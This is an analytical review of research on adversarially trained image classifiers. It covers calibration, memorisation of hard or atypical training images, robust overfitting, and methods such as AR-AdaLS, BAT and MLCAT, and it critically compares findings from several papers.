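In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined whether a network's confidence is least reliable on the images that are easiest to attack. They used ordinary networks, not adversarially trained ones, with accuracies of 91.4% on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet.

For each test image, they searched for the smallest change, measured in ℓ2 norm, that altered the network's prediction. If this change is small, the image lies close to a decision boundary, where a network should have low confidence. They then sorted the images by the size of this change into ten equal groups and compared accuracy with confidence in each.

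Accuracy and confidence were both lowest for the most easily attacked images, but confidence did not fall far enough to match accuracy. Predictions for these images were generally the most overconfident and had the highest ECE. ECE was close to zero for the images that were hardest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, because predictions for its most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting. When they trained the same network several times, the predicted probabilities also varied more for easily attacked images.

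This pattern compares images within one network, whereas adversarial training changes the whole network, so it does not imply that adversarial training will improve calibration. The RobustBench results show that a network can become harder to attack and also less well calibrated on clean images. The pattern suggests that the same amount of confidence correction will not suit all images, and that training labels could account for the difference.

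Qin and colleagues built a training method on this idea, called adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing (AR-AdaLS). Ordinary label smoothing reduces the target probability of the correct class by the same amount for every image. AR-AdaLS chooses a separate amount for each group of images:

1. Attack an ordinary network of the same architecture to find out how easily each image changes class. Use the results to sort the training images into groups, and do the same with a separate validation set.
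2. Start training with a target probability of 1 for the correct class in every group.
3. After each epoch, measure the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each validation group.
4. Multiply this difference by a fixed step size and subtract it from the target probability for the matching training group. Keep the result between 1 divided by the number of classes and 1.
5. Divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes and continue training.

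Suppose a validation group has a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the step size is 0.5. The target for the matching training group then falls from 1 to 0.95. If the network later becomes underconfident on that group, the target rises again. The method needs validation images because a network can fit its training images so closely that it is almost 100% confident on nearly all of them.

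AR-AdaLS uses the attack only to sort the images, and trains the network on clean ones. Repeating the attack during training would rank the images more accurately, but Qin and colleagues found that ranking them once in advance was sufficient. On all three datasets, the method improved calibration more than earlier forms of label smoothing did, especially on images that differed from the training data. It also made predictions more consistent between training runs.

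## Tests that separate learning from memorising

A network that classifies an attacked training image correctly may have learned a pattern that many images share, or it may have memorised that one image's label. Its confidence doesn't reliably show which, because by the end of training it can be close to 100% in both cases. Researchers tell the two apart by changing the training set. They can replace true labels with random ones, which removes any pattern to learn, or leave some images out and check whether the network still classifies them correctly.

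### Training on random labels

Dong and colleagues tested whether a network can memorise an entire training set during adversarial training. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a label drawn at random from the ten classes, then adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Nothing in an image predicts a random label, so a network can fit such labels only by memorising them. Networks do this easily in ordinary training. Adversarial training demands more because the network must also give the random label to every allowed alteration of the image, which requires a far more complicated boundary between classes.

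With true labels, plain adversarial training and TRADES both reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images. With random labels, TRADES still reached 99.55%, but plain adversarial training failed to converge. Dong and colleagues saw the same contrast on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures, and with an ℓ2 budget, although TRADES fell short of 100% on SVHN.

The TRADES result proves that the network can memorise 50,000 images under attack, but not that networks memorise when the labels are correct and there are patterns to learn. On new images, the network trained on random labels had a clean accuracy of 9.79%, about chance level, and a robust accuracy of 0.15%.

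Dong and colleagues conclude that common regularisers do not significantly affect this ability to memorise, but their figures for TRADES suggest a larger effect. These regularisers include augmentation (random crops and flips), weight decay (which penalises large weights) and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training).

| Regularisation | Robust training accuracy, true labels | Robust training accuracy, random labels |
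|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65% | 99.55% |
| Weight decay | 99.53% | 99.53% |
| Dropout | 99.40% | 92.23% |
| Augmentation | 97.03% | 86.10% |
| Weight decay and dropout | 99.20% | 81.57% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 97.28% | 69.62% |

Accuracy on the clean training images stayed above 99% in every row, so the regularisers mainly hindered memorisation under attack. Robust networks are usually trained with settings close to those in the last row, so they can memorise less than the headline figure suggests.

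Dong and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels, and test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the false ones. Plain adversarial training could memorise false labels when they were a minority, but failed to converge when 80% of the labels were random.

It is hard to tell from a trained network's weights whether the network has memorised its training examples. Dong and colleagues compared four measures of complexity that other researchers had linked to robust accuracy on new images. On three of them, networks trained on random labels could look simpler than networks trained on true labels. The fourth, which measures how little the loss changes when the weights change, was more reliable.

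### Why plain adversarial training fails on random labels

Dong and colleagues first tried larger networks, a weaker one-step attack, other optimisers and other learning rates, but none of these made plain adversarial training converge on random labels. It did converge with a perturbation budget of 1/255, but not with 2/255 or more. They concluded that the problem lay in the loss function.

TRADES has a separate loss term for clean images. When trained on random labels, its clean training accuracy rose during roughly the first 25 epochs while its robust training accuracy did not. The network memorised the clean images first and their attacked versions later. Plain adversarial training has no such early stage, because its loss uses only attacked images.

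Dong and colleagues argue that this makes its gradients unstable. Let L(θ) be the loss on a clean image for a network with parameters θ, and J(θ) the largest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most K per unit of change in the image. Then, for any two settings of the parameters,

‖∇J(θ₁) − ∇J(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ + 2εK

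The proof starts at θ₁, where the attacked image is at most ε from the original, so its gradient differs from the clean gradient by at most εK. The same bound holds at θ₂, so the two differences together add at most 2εK.

When θ₁ and θ₂ are almost equal, so are the clean gradients. The first term on the right is then close to zero, but the second term does not shrink. If ε is 0.03 and K is 10, the gradient may jump by 0.6 however small the training step. This can happen because a tiny change in the parameters may lead the attack to produce a quite different altered image.

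The bound allows such jumps but does not prove that they occur. It also cannot explain the contrast with TRADES, which has a similar bound with an extra term of 2βεK′, where K′ is a different constant and nobody knows how it compares with K. The bound does not depend on whether the labels are true, although plain adversarial training converges on true labels.

The stronger evidence comes from Dong and colleagues' measurements of gradients. When they moved the parameters of an untrained network a short way in a random direction, the gradient of plain adversarial training changed abruptly, while those of TRADES and the clean loss changed smoothly. They also compared the gradients from correctly and wrongly labelled images in a run with 80% random labels. Early in ordinary training, the correctly labelled images had larger gradients, which helped the network learn to classify. In plain adversarial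 training, the two were almost the same size, so the false labels could outweigh the true ones.

As a further check, they mixed a clean loss into plain adversarial training:

(1 − γ) · L(θ) + γ · J(θ), with γ rising gradually from 0 to 1

This version converged when trained on random labels. By the end, γ is 1 and the loss is exactly that of plain adversarial training, so the network had enough capacity, and the original failure occurred because training could not find a solution from a random start. This result is consistent with the gradient explanation but does not isolate the cause. By the time γ is large, the network has had a chance to memorise the clean images, which may matter as much as the steadier gradients.

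### Leaving hard images out

Training on random labels shows what a network can memorise. Lee and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) used a hold-out test to find out what a network does memorise when the labels are true. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by accumulated 0-1 loss, the number of times a network gets an image wrong during training. They then adversarially trained one network on all 50,000 images and another on the 45,000 left after removing the 5,000 hardest, and attacked both networks on those 5,000 images.

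The network trained on the hard images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while the network trained without them scored about 0%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still recognised many of them under attack, because it had learned enough from the other 45,000 images.

Although a score of 0% is below chance, the network may still have learned something about the hard images. If it recognises an image only weakly, an attack can always push it to a wrong answer, so its clean accuracy on the same images could be much higher.

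Another experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this reading. They trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest images, then measured test accuracy.

| Training | Clean, from easiest | Clean, from hardest | Robust, from easiest | Robust, from hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.46% | 77.60% | – | – |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 75.66% | 45.47% | 62.00% | 22.54% |
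| Adversarial, 4/255 | 69.65% | 32.17% | 51.51% | 9.04% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 61.63% | 19.92% | 39.56% | 8.68% |

With ordinary training, models learned almost as much from the hardest images as from the easiest, so most of the hard images must have informative labels. Models learned almost nothing robust from the hard images when trained adversarially with a budget of 8/255. Their robust accuracy was 8.68%, below the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every image the same answer.

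### Choosing images by their errors

The hold-out test is partly circular. Lee and colleagues chose the 5,000 hardest images because networks often misclassified them during training. A network that keeps getting an image wrong while training on it is unlikely to get it right without that training. The low score on held-out hard images and the better score on easy ones therefore follow partly from how the researchers chose the images. The test also leaves out the 40,000 images in between, many of which a network may partly learn and partly memorise.

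The network fitted nearly all of the hard images by the end of training. The selection did not guarantee this, because the images could have stayed misclassified. The large gap in score between training with and without these images is good evidence that the network memorised them. However, the selection exaggerates the contrast between hard and easy images because it compares the two extremes.

A fairer test would calculate a memorisation value for every image, which doesn't require picking out misclassified images first. Lee and colleagues list this as one way to identify hard examples, but it required too much computation. One adversarial training run of 200 epochs took them 47 hours on a single graphics processor. Repeating that run 50,000 times, leaving out a different image each time, would take the same processor about 268 years. Estimating the values from random subsets of the images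 requires far fewer runs, but still many.

Removing 5,000 images at once also measures something different from removing one. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates self-influence, which the memorisation value measures, from cross-influence between examples, and the hold-out test combines the two. If the hard set contains two photographs of the same unusual bird, training on one might help the network recognise the other, but the test removes both. The individual memorisation values could therefore be lower than the group result implies.

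Some evidence avoids the circularity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes a study of training images that ordinary networks classify correctly but adversarially trained networks do not. These images had higher self-influence than the training set as a whole. *APEX* (2026) reports that, in ordinary training, examples with high memorisation values tend to be atypical or hard to learn. Choosing images by memorisation value would therefore probably select many of the same images as choosing them by the errors networks make on them.

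### The robustly unlearnable set

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, identified hard images in a stricter way, by looking for those that every network misclassified. They are a different team from Lee and colleagues. For each architecture, they followed these steps:

1. Train networks with six methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and robust distillation from each of four published teachers. Repeat each method with ten random seeds, which gives 60 networks.
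2. Take each network from its best epoch, when its robust test accuracy was highest.
3. Attack all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD.
4. Label an image "unlearnable" if all 60 networks misclassify it, and "learnable" if all 60 classify it correctly.

MobileNet-V2, in the first row below, is a small network designed for phones. The two WideResNets are the largest.

| Architecture | Unlearnable | Learnable | Neither |
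|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 28,693 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

At least one WideResNet-34-10 got right at least 7,420 of the images that every MobileNet-V2 got wrong, so hardness depends on the network as well as the image. This also suggests that wrong labels are not the main reason these images are hard.

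A larger network can fit more of the hard images, so the size of the set varies between networks, but the order of difficulty varies much less. Dong and colleagues ranked all the training images by their loss under attack in a WideResNet-28-10 and a ResNet-18. Kendall's rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.78, which means the networks put about 89% of pairs of images in the same order. For two networks of the same architecture, the correlation was 0.85.

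The number of unlearnable images also depends on the attack budget. For ResNet-18, Lee and Chung found 38 at a budget of 2/255, 642 at 4/255, 2,518 at 6/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255.

The training method also has a large effect on how many images a group of models all misclassify. Ten WideResNet-34-10s with plain adversarial training all misclassified the same 2,608 images, while ten that learned from one of the teachers had 9,682 such images. The unlearnable set contains only the images on which all six methods fail, so adding a seventh method could shrink it further.

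Lee and Chung found such sets on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the set has 14,727 images for MobileNet-V2, 6,867 for ResNet-18 and 1,652 for WideResNet-28-10. For WideResNet-34-10, the paper gives the same totals as on CIFAR-10 (1,559 unlearnable and 16,397 learnable), which is probably a copying error. On Tiny-ImageNet, 30 networks of one architecture all misclassified the same 25,391 of the 100,000 training images.

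These images are "unlearnable" only at the best epoch. By the end of training, a ResNet-18 can fit nearly all of them under attack. Their memorisation value is therefore close to zero at the best epoch, but it later rises towards 1 if the network would still get them wrong without training on them.

Lee and Chung interpret the larger networks' smaller unlearnable sets as a sign that these networks can represent more robust features. But a larger network might instead have memorised more images by its best epoch. The hold-out test of Lee and colleagues, which also used a WideResNet-28-10, gives some reason to suspect this. At most 1,697 of their 5,000 hardest images could be in the unlearnable set for that architecture, yet the network classified almost none of the 5,000 correctly under attack when it had not trained on them. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different training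 recipes. Repeating the hold-out test on the images that only large networks can fit would help settle the question.

### Shuffling the labels of hard images

Memorised images can still be useful, as Feldman argued for examples from rare groups. Lee and colleagues tested whether the true labels of hard images help in this way by giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels before training and leaving the other 45,000 unchanged. The table compares accuracy at the end of training.

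| Method | Labels of the hardest 5,000 | Clean | Robust (PGD) | Robust (A³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Original | 86.82% | 50.25% | 46.07% |
| Plain adversarial training | Random | 82.31% | 49.32% | 45.67% |
| TRADES | Original | 84.83% | 51.43% | 46.69% |
| TRADES | Random | 82.11% | 50.64% | 46.15% |

Robust accuracy under A³ fell by only 0.4 and 0.5 points, about as much as expected from chance with 10,000 test images, so the true labels of the hard images contributed almost nothing to the final robust accuracy. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the labels of the 5,000 easiest images instead, robust accuracy declined throughout training.

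Clean accuracy fell more, by 4.5 points with plain adversarial training and 2.7 with TRADES. Removing the same images lowered it by only 0.8 and 0.1 points, so most of the loss came from the false labels rather than from the absence of true ones.

Lee and Chung ran a similar test on ResNet-18, using plain adversarial training. They shuffled the labels of the unlearnable set and kept all the others correct. The network fitted the random labels almost perfectly under attack, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the original labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images greatly reduced robust test accuracy.

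This test is less circular than the hold-out test because it measures accuracy on test images that played no part in choosing the hard ones. The comparison with learnable images still needs care, because false labels on those images may do some of their damage by contradicting what the network learns from other images, and not by removing useful labels. A false label on a clear picture of a cat contradicts what the network learns from thousands of similar pictures, but a false label on an image it can't interpret contradicts very little.

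In the shuffling tests, robust accuracy declines in the same way whether or not the hard images have true labels. This does not prove that hard images cause robust overfitting, which would require removing them to see whether robust accuracy still declines. However, Lee and Chung prove, for a simplified network, that fitting such images can cause the decline.

The timing is consistent with that explanation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, when the learning rate fell at epoch 100, accuracy on the hardest attacked training images started to rise and robust test accuracy began to drop rapidly. Accuracy on the easiest training images did not change. But the lower learning rate affects the whole network, so the timing alone does not establish the cause.

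Lee and Chung also examined which test images a ResNet-18 lost during the decline. With plain adversarial training, 10.2% of the test images were correct under attack at the best epoch but wrong at the end, and 3.3% went from wrong to correct. The final network still classified more than 95% of the lost images correctly without an attack. Late training had moved the decision boundary closer to these images.

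## Removing hard examples or adding data

The shuffling tests kept hard images in the training set, but several groups have removed them. In most of these experiments, robust accuracy rises by one or two percentage points, clean accuracy falls, and the late decline in robust accuracy shrinks but does not disappear.

### Training with fewer atypical images

Xu and colleagues first adversarially trained two networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10, on all of CIFAR-100. By the end of training, both correctly classified nearly all the atypical training images when the images were unperturbed. Under attack, the ResNet-18 got about 80% right and the WideResNet nearly 100%. As the networks memorised these images, their clean accuracy on atypical test images rose to about 40%, but their robust accuracy on those test images stayed near 10% throughout training.

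Memorising rare images therefore helps with similar new ones, as Feldman argued, but almost only when there is no attack. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an ordinary one, and a rare kind of image may appear in the training set only once.

In a second experiment, they varied the number of atypical images. Every training set contained all the typical images (those with a memorisation value below 0.02) and none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. They tested the networks only on typical test images, excluding any that depended heavily on an atypical training image or that ordinary networks got right in fewer than 80% of training runs.

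The adversarially trained ResNet-18 ended training with 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images when its training set had no atypical images, compared with 85% and 44% when it had all of them. Atypical images did not cause this harm in ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, ordinarily trained networks did slightly better on typical images when the training set included the atypical ones.

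These figures come from the end of training, when robust overfitting is at its worst. In a separate run on all of CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 from its best epoch and found 90.6% clean and 59.0% robust accuracy on typical images. That robust accuracy is well above the 52% for the network trained to the end without atypical images. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different schedules, but it suggests that atypical images do most of their harm late in training. They can't be the only cause of the decline, because accuracy on typical images also fell slightly in the run without them.

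### Images that resemble another class

Xu and colleagues think the harm comes mainly from atypical images that look like members of another class. For example, one CIFAR-100 image labelled "plate" looks very much like an apple. A network that learns to classify this image as a plate may misclassify apples as plates.

An ordinary network can memorise the same photograph without this side effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely more on features meaningful to people, such as overall shape, and the plate shares these features with apples.

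To check this, they compared the networks' representations of typical images in the second-to-last layer. The average cosine distance between images of different classes was 0.66 for the ResNet-18 trained without atypical images, 0.62 with a fifth of them and 0.59 with all of them. The classes had moved closer together, which should make them easier to confuse. However, the formula printed in the paper for this distance is the formula for cosine similarity, which falls as two vectors move apart, so the conclusion holds only if the reported values are distances. The experiment also added atypical images at random, so it doesn't isolate the ones that resemble another class.

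Xu and colleagues designed Benign Adversarial Training (BAT) to reduce the influence of these misleading images while still learning from the other atypical ones.

1. Attack each training image and record q, the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class.
2. If the image is atypical and the network misclassifies it, multiply its loss by exp(−αq). All other images keep a weight of 1.
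3. Add a loss term that pulls together the representations of typical images from the same class and pushes different classes apart.

If the network assigns an 80% probability to "apple" for an attacked image of a plate, the image's weight falls to 0.45 with α = 1 and to 0.20 with α = 2. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Clean, all | Robust, all (AutoAttack) | Clean, atypical | Robust, atypical (PGD) |
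|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, most robust epoch | 56.9% | 23.6% | 29.5% | 7.7% |
| Plain, epoch with best clean accuracy | 57.8% | 20.2% | 40.1% | 8.3% |
| BAT, α = 1 | 59.5% | 24.3% | 36.3% | 8.7% |
| BAT, α = 2 | 59.3% | 24.0% | 33.1% | 7.4% |

With plain adversarial training, one has to choose between an early network that is more robust and a late one that has learned more atypical images. BAT largely avoids this choice. Most of its advantage over the early network is in clean accuracy, and it barely improves robustness on atypical images. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, BAT raised clean and robust accuracy by 2.3 points each, to 62.0% and 24.8%. Applying it to a new dataset takes a lot of computation because it needs a memorisation value for every training image.

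### Pruning the hardest images

Lee and colleagues chose the images to remove by accumulated 0-1 loss instead. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on all of CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, then dropped some of the images and continued to epoch 110. The learning rate fell at epoch 100, so the network had seen the hard images many times but stopped training on them before the stage when it would have memorised them. The table shows accuracy at the best epoch.

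| Images removed | Clean | Robust (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the images raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest fifth lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points and had almost no effect on clean accuracy. The images most useful for robustness therefore contribute little to clean accuracy, at least at this stage of training.

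When Lee and colleagues varied the number of hard images they removed, robust accuracy peaked with about 20% of the training set removed and then fell. Beyond that point, they were presumably discarding images from which the network could still learn something robust. The peak differed for other perturbation budgets, so anyone applying the method would have to search for the right cut-off for each budget.

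The benefit was also smaller at smaller budgets. The next table shows the change in percentage points after removing the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is again measured under A³.

| Budget | Plain, clean | Plain, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | −0.75 | +0.76 | −1.59 | +0.56 |
| 4/255 | −0.54 | +0.68 | −1.24 | −0.18 |
| 2/255 | −1.22 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.60 |

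Keeping the hard images helped on both measures at 2/255. Each change in robust accuracy is small enough to be partly due to chance, but the changes follow the same order for both training methods. A small perturbation budget leaves more images learnable, as Lee and Chung's counts of unlearnable images also suggest.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 labelled training images. Robust accuracy under A³ rose in all eight comparisons (two training methods on four datasets), though in one case by only 0.03 points. Under PGD it rose in four and fell in four. A³ is the more reliable attack, so its results should count for more, but the improvement is modest because half the comparisons don't show it under PGD.

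#### Does pruning stop robust overfitting?

These comparisons use the best epoch, so they don't measure the late decline. When Lee and colleagues trained without the 5,000 hardest images from the start, robust accuracy under A³ at the end of training rose from 46.07% to 48.81% with plain adversarial training and from 46.69% to 48.78% with TRADES. These gains are larger than those at the best epoch, as expected if hard images contribute to robust overfitting.

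The decline remained substantial, however. With plain adversarial training, the full training set gave 51.80% at the best epoch and 46.07% at the end, a difference of 5.7 points. Without the hardest tenth of the images, the figures were 52.56% and 48.81%, a difference of 3.8 points. This suggests that the hardest tenth accounts for about a third of the decline. The estimate is rough because the two figures in each pair come from different experiments, and the images were absent for longer in one of them.

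Lee and colleagues got a clearer result from a smaller experiment. They trained a network on the 10,000 hardest images and 10,000 random ones until the learning rate fell, then continued with all 20,000, only the random images, or only the hard ones. Robust test accuracy rose when training continued on only the random images and fell in the other two cases. But hard images made up at least half of this training set, far more than in CIFAR-10 as a whole, so the effect is probably exaggerated.

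#### Pruning and class balance

CIFAR-10's bird, cat, deer, dog and frog classes contain many more hard images than its vehicle and horse classes, so dropping the hardest images also changes the proportions of the classes. Lee and colleagues checked whether this mattered by removing a tenth of the training set in two ways, taking either the hardest images regardless of class or the hardest 500 from each class. The table shows robust accuracy under A³ with TRADES, which was 54.08% without pruning.

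| Difficulty score | Regardless of class | 500 per class |
|---|---|---|
| C-score | 54.25% | 53.97% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 54.45% | 54.01% |
| EL2N | 54.28% | 54.07% |
| 0-1 loss | 54.64% | 54.22% |

Balanced pruning gave almost no improvement with any of the four scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that one should ignore class balance, because a balanced selection keeps some very hard images and removes easier ones instead.

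Part of the gain may instead come from the change in class proportions. Under attack, their plain network classified 67.6% of images from the five easier classes correctly, but only 36.0% from the five harder ones. A network trained on fewer cats and dogs may predict those classes less often and so make fewer mistakes on other classes. That would raise average robust accuracy even if the removed images were not harmful in themselves. One could test this by removing random images in the same class proportions as the hardest ones. If robust accuracy rose as much, the gain would not be due to the difficulty of the removed images.

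### Training on hard images alone

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training at 8/255 on only the 10,000 hardest images failed, although ordinary training on them worked. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, had already found the same with equal numbers of images from each class, so class imbalance can't explain the failure.

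Liu and colleagues measure an image's difficulty by its loss under attack, averaged over all training epochs, and rank the images from 0 (hardest) to 1 (easiest). The ranking depends little on the network. An image's rank changed by about 0.03 on average between a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34, compared with about 0.33 for two unrelated rankings. The ranking depends much more on the attack, since ranks based on clean images and on PGD-attacked images differed by 0.17. An image can therefore be fairly easy in ordinary training and hard in adversarial training.

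Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, on 10,000 random ones, or on the hardest 10,000. Robust accuracy declined late in training with the random images but not with the easiest. With the hardest, it never rose clearly above the 10% expected from guessing, even when they changed the optimiser and the learning rate or trained for 600 epochs instead of 200. The results on SVHN were similar, and the late decline became worse as the perturbation budget grew.

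Liu and colleagues also trained on all 50,000 images and tracked the loss in ten groups ordered by difficulty. The network fitted the easiest groups first. The loss on the hardest groups fell quickly only in the late phase, just as robust test error began to rise. They conclude that trying to fit hard images causes this rise. As with Lee and colleagues' learning curves, the lower learning rate could have caused both changes, so the experiments on subsets are stronger evidence.

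#### A linear model of easy and hard data

Liu and colleagues support their conclusion with a simple mathematical model. The data form two classes, whose centres lie at r·η and −r·η, where η is a fixed direction of length 1. A large r puts the classes far apart and makes the examples easy. The population mixes several levels of difficulty, and level k has separation rₖ and makes up a share pₖ. A linear classifier trains adversarially on examples from a single level with separation r. Its expected robust error on the whole population is then

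R = Σₖ pₖ · Q( rₖ · g(r) − ε )

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and g(r) measures how closely the learned direction matches η. Easier training examples give a larger g and so a smaller error.

Suppose all the test examples have a separation of 2, and g is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.5 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the error rates are 3.6% and 15.9%. With ε = 0.5, they are 9.7% and 30.9%, so the gap widens from 12 to 21 percentage points. The gap keeps widening until ε reaches 1.4, then narrows because both classifiers fail.

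The model explains why the choice of training examples matters more under attack. But it compares training only on hard examples with training only on easy ones, so it doesn't establish that adding hard examples to easy ones does harm, which is the practical question.

Liu and colleagues also estimated each trained network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible change in output per unit of change in the input. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of this size, so they calculated an upper limit. At a budget of 8/255, the limit was 39 times as high for the network trained on the hardest images as for the one trained on the easiest. At 2/255, it was 12 times as high. Upper limits can be far above the true values, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that fitting hard images requires a more jagged boundary between the classes.

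#### Whether hard images are still worth having

Liu and colleagues trained networks on the easiest 10,000 images, the easiest 20,000, and so on up to the full 50,000. The networks from the final epoch did not always improve as the training set grew, but those from the best epoch did. This suggests that someone who stops training early should keep the hard images. That seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who also compared best epochs but got higher robust accuracy by removing the hardest fifth.

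The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Lee and colleagues trained their network on the hard images for 90 epochs before removing them, so it may have learned what was useful in them without memorising the rest. Liu and colleagues' networks never saw the images that were left out. Lee and colleagues also used a larger network. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in the journal version of the earlier paper, conclude that training should use its data adaptively, which allows hard images to stay in the training set with less influence.

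### The case against small-loss images

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute robust overfitting to easy images rather than hard ones. They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255. At small budgets, where robust accuracy did not decline, most attacked training images had a small loss. At large budgets, where it did decline, many had a small loss and many had a large one.

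They then removed images according to each image's current loss, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy still declined markedly when they removed large-loss images starting at about epoch 100, but the decline disappeared when they removed small-loss images from the start of training. They concluded that small-loss images cause robust overfitting. They argue that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on some images becomes too weak for the network to learn anything useful, and training on those images then does harm.

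Yu and colleagues therefore proposed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which trains as usual on large-loss images but raises the loss on any image whose loss is below a threshold. One version multiplies these small losses, and another shifts the network's weights slightly to raise them before computing the training update. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

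| Method | PGD, best | PGD, end | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| MLCAT, multiplied loss | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| MLCAT, shifted weights | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

The version that multiplies the loss appears very robust under PGD, but most of that robustness is illusory, because AutoAttack reduces it far below that of plain adversarial training. Yu and colleagues used this version only to test their explanation. The version that shifts the weights almost eliminates the decline under both attacks and raises the best result. But shifting weights is already known to improve robust accuracy by itself, so this improvement doesn't prove that small-loss images caused the decline.

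*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that, with the second version, the network gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.4 on the training images at epoch 200, and only 20% of the images had a loss below 0.5. Adding an ordinary loss on clean images raised clean accuracy, lowered robust accuracy and increased the share of images with a small loss. Preventing a close fit thus lowers clean accuracy, much as removing hard images does.

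### Average loss and current loss

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues average an image's loss over the whole run, while Yu and colleagues use its loss at a given moment. Consider two training images over 200 epochs:

| Image | Loss, epochs 1–100 | Loss, epochs 101–200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unusual photograph | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.45 |

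Measured by the average, the unusual photograph is much harder, but at epoch 150 both images count as small-loss. Yu and colleagues set the small-loss threshold for CIFAR-10 at 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.22 for the correct class. For CIFAR-100, the threshold is 4.0, a probability of just 0.018. The small-loss group therefore includes far more than the easy images.

Yu and colleagues' own results support this reading. They separated images whose loss was already small before the learning rate fell from those whose loss became small only afterwards, and found that the second group was mainly responsible for the decline. Those images behave like the unusual photograph. Liu and colleagues saw the same change in their hardest groups, whose loss fell quickly late in training.

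The result with the easiest 10,000 images supports the same conclusion. The network reaches a small loss on these clear images early, yet robust accuracy did not decline. A small loss is therefore not harmful in itself, and the damage seems to come from images that the network fits late.

The result of removing large-loss images is harder to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' account. The hardest images should have a large loss at epoch 100, so if they were the main cause of the decline, removing them should have prevented it. It may not have done so partly because Yu and colleagues' method checks the loss in every mini-batch, the small group of images used for one training step, and skips an image only while its loss is in the chosen range. If training on other images and the lower learning rate bring a hard image's loss below the cut-off, the image returns to training and the network can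 memorise it.

Skipping small-loss images, by contrast, leaves out each image only while the network fits it well. An image returns to training if its loss rises again, so the network can learn from every image but can't fit any of them closely, including the hard ones. This would stop memorisation without requiring anyone to identify the images that cause it.

The way difficulty is measured therefore explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because part of the decline remained when Lee and colleagues removed a fixed set of hard images. Images of middling difficulty, which a network also fits late, may account for some of the remaining decline. One could test this by taking the images whose loss becomes small after the learning rate falls, splitting them by average loss, and removing each half in a separate run. Liu and colleagues' account predicts that removing the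 half with the higher average loss would help more. If removing either half helped equally, the late fall in loss would be a better explanation than difficulty.

### Adding real or generated images

If rare images harm robustness because there are too few of each kind, adding data should help. Liu and colleagues tested this by briefly fine-tuning adversarially trained networks with additional images. For CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 photographs from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 comes from, labelled by a network. For SVHN, they used about 531,000 extra house numbers that are somewhat easier than the originals. Half of every mini-batch came from the original training set. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for SVHN.

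| Further training | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | SVHN, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.01% | 67.77% |
| 1 epoch | 54.11% | 70.81% |
| 5 epochs | 55.49% | 72.18% |

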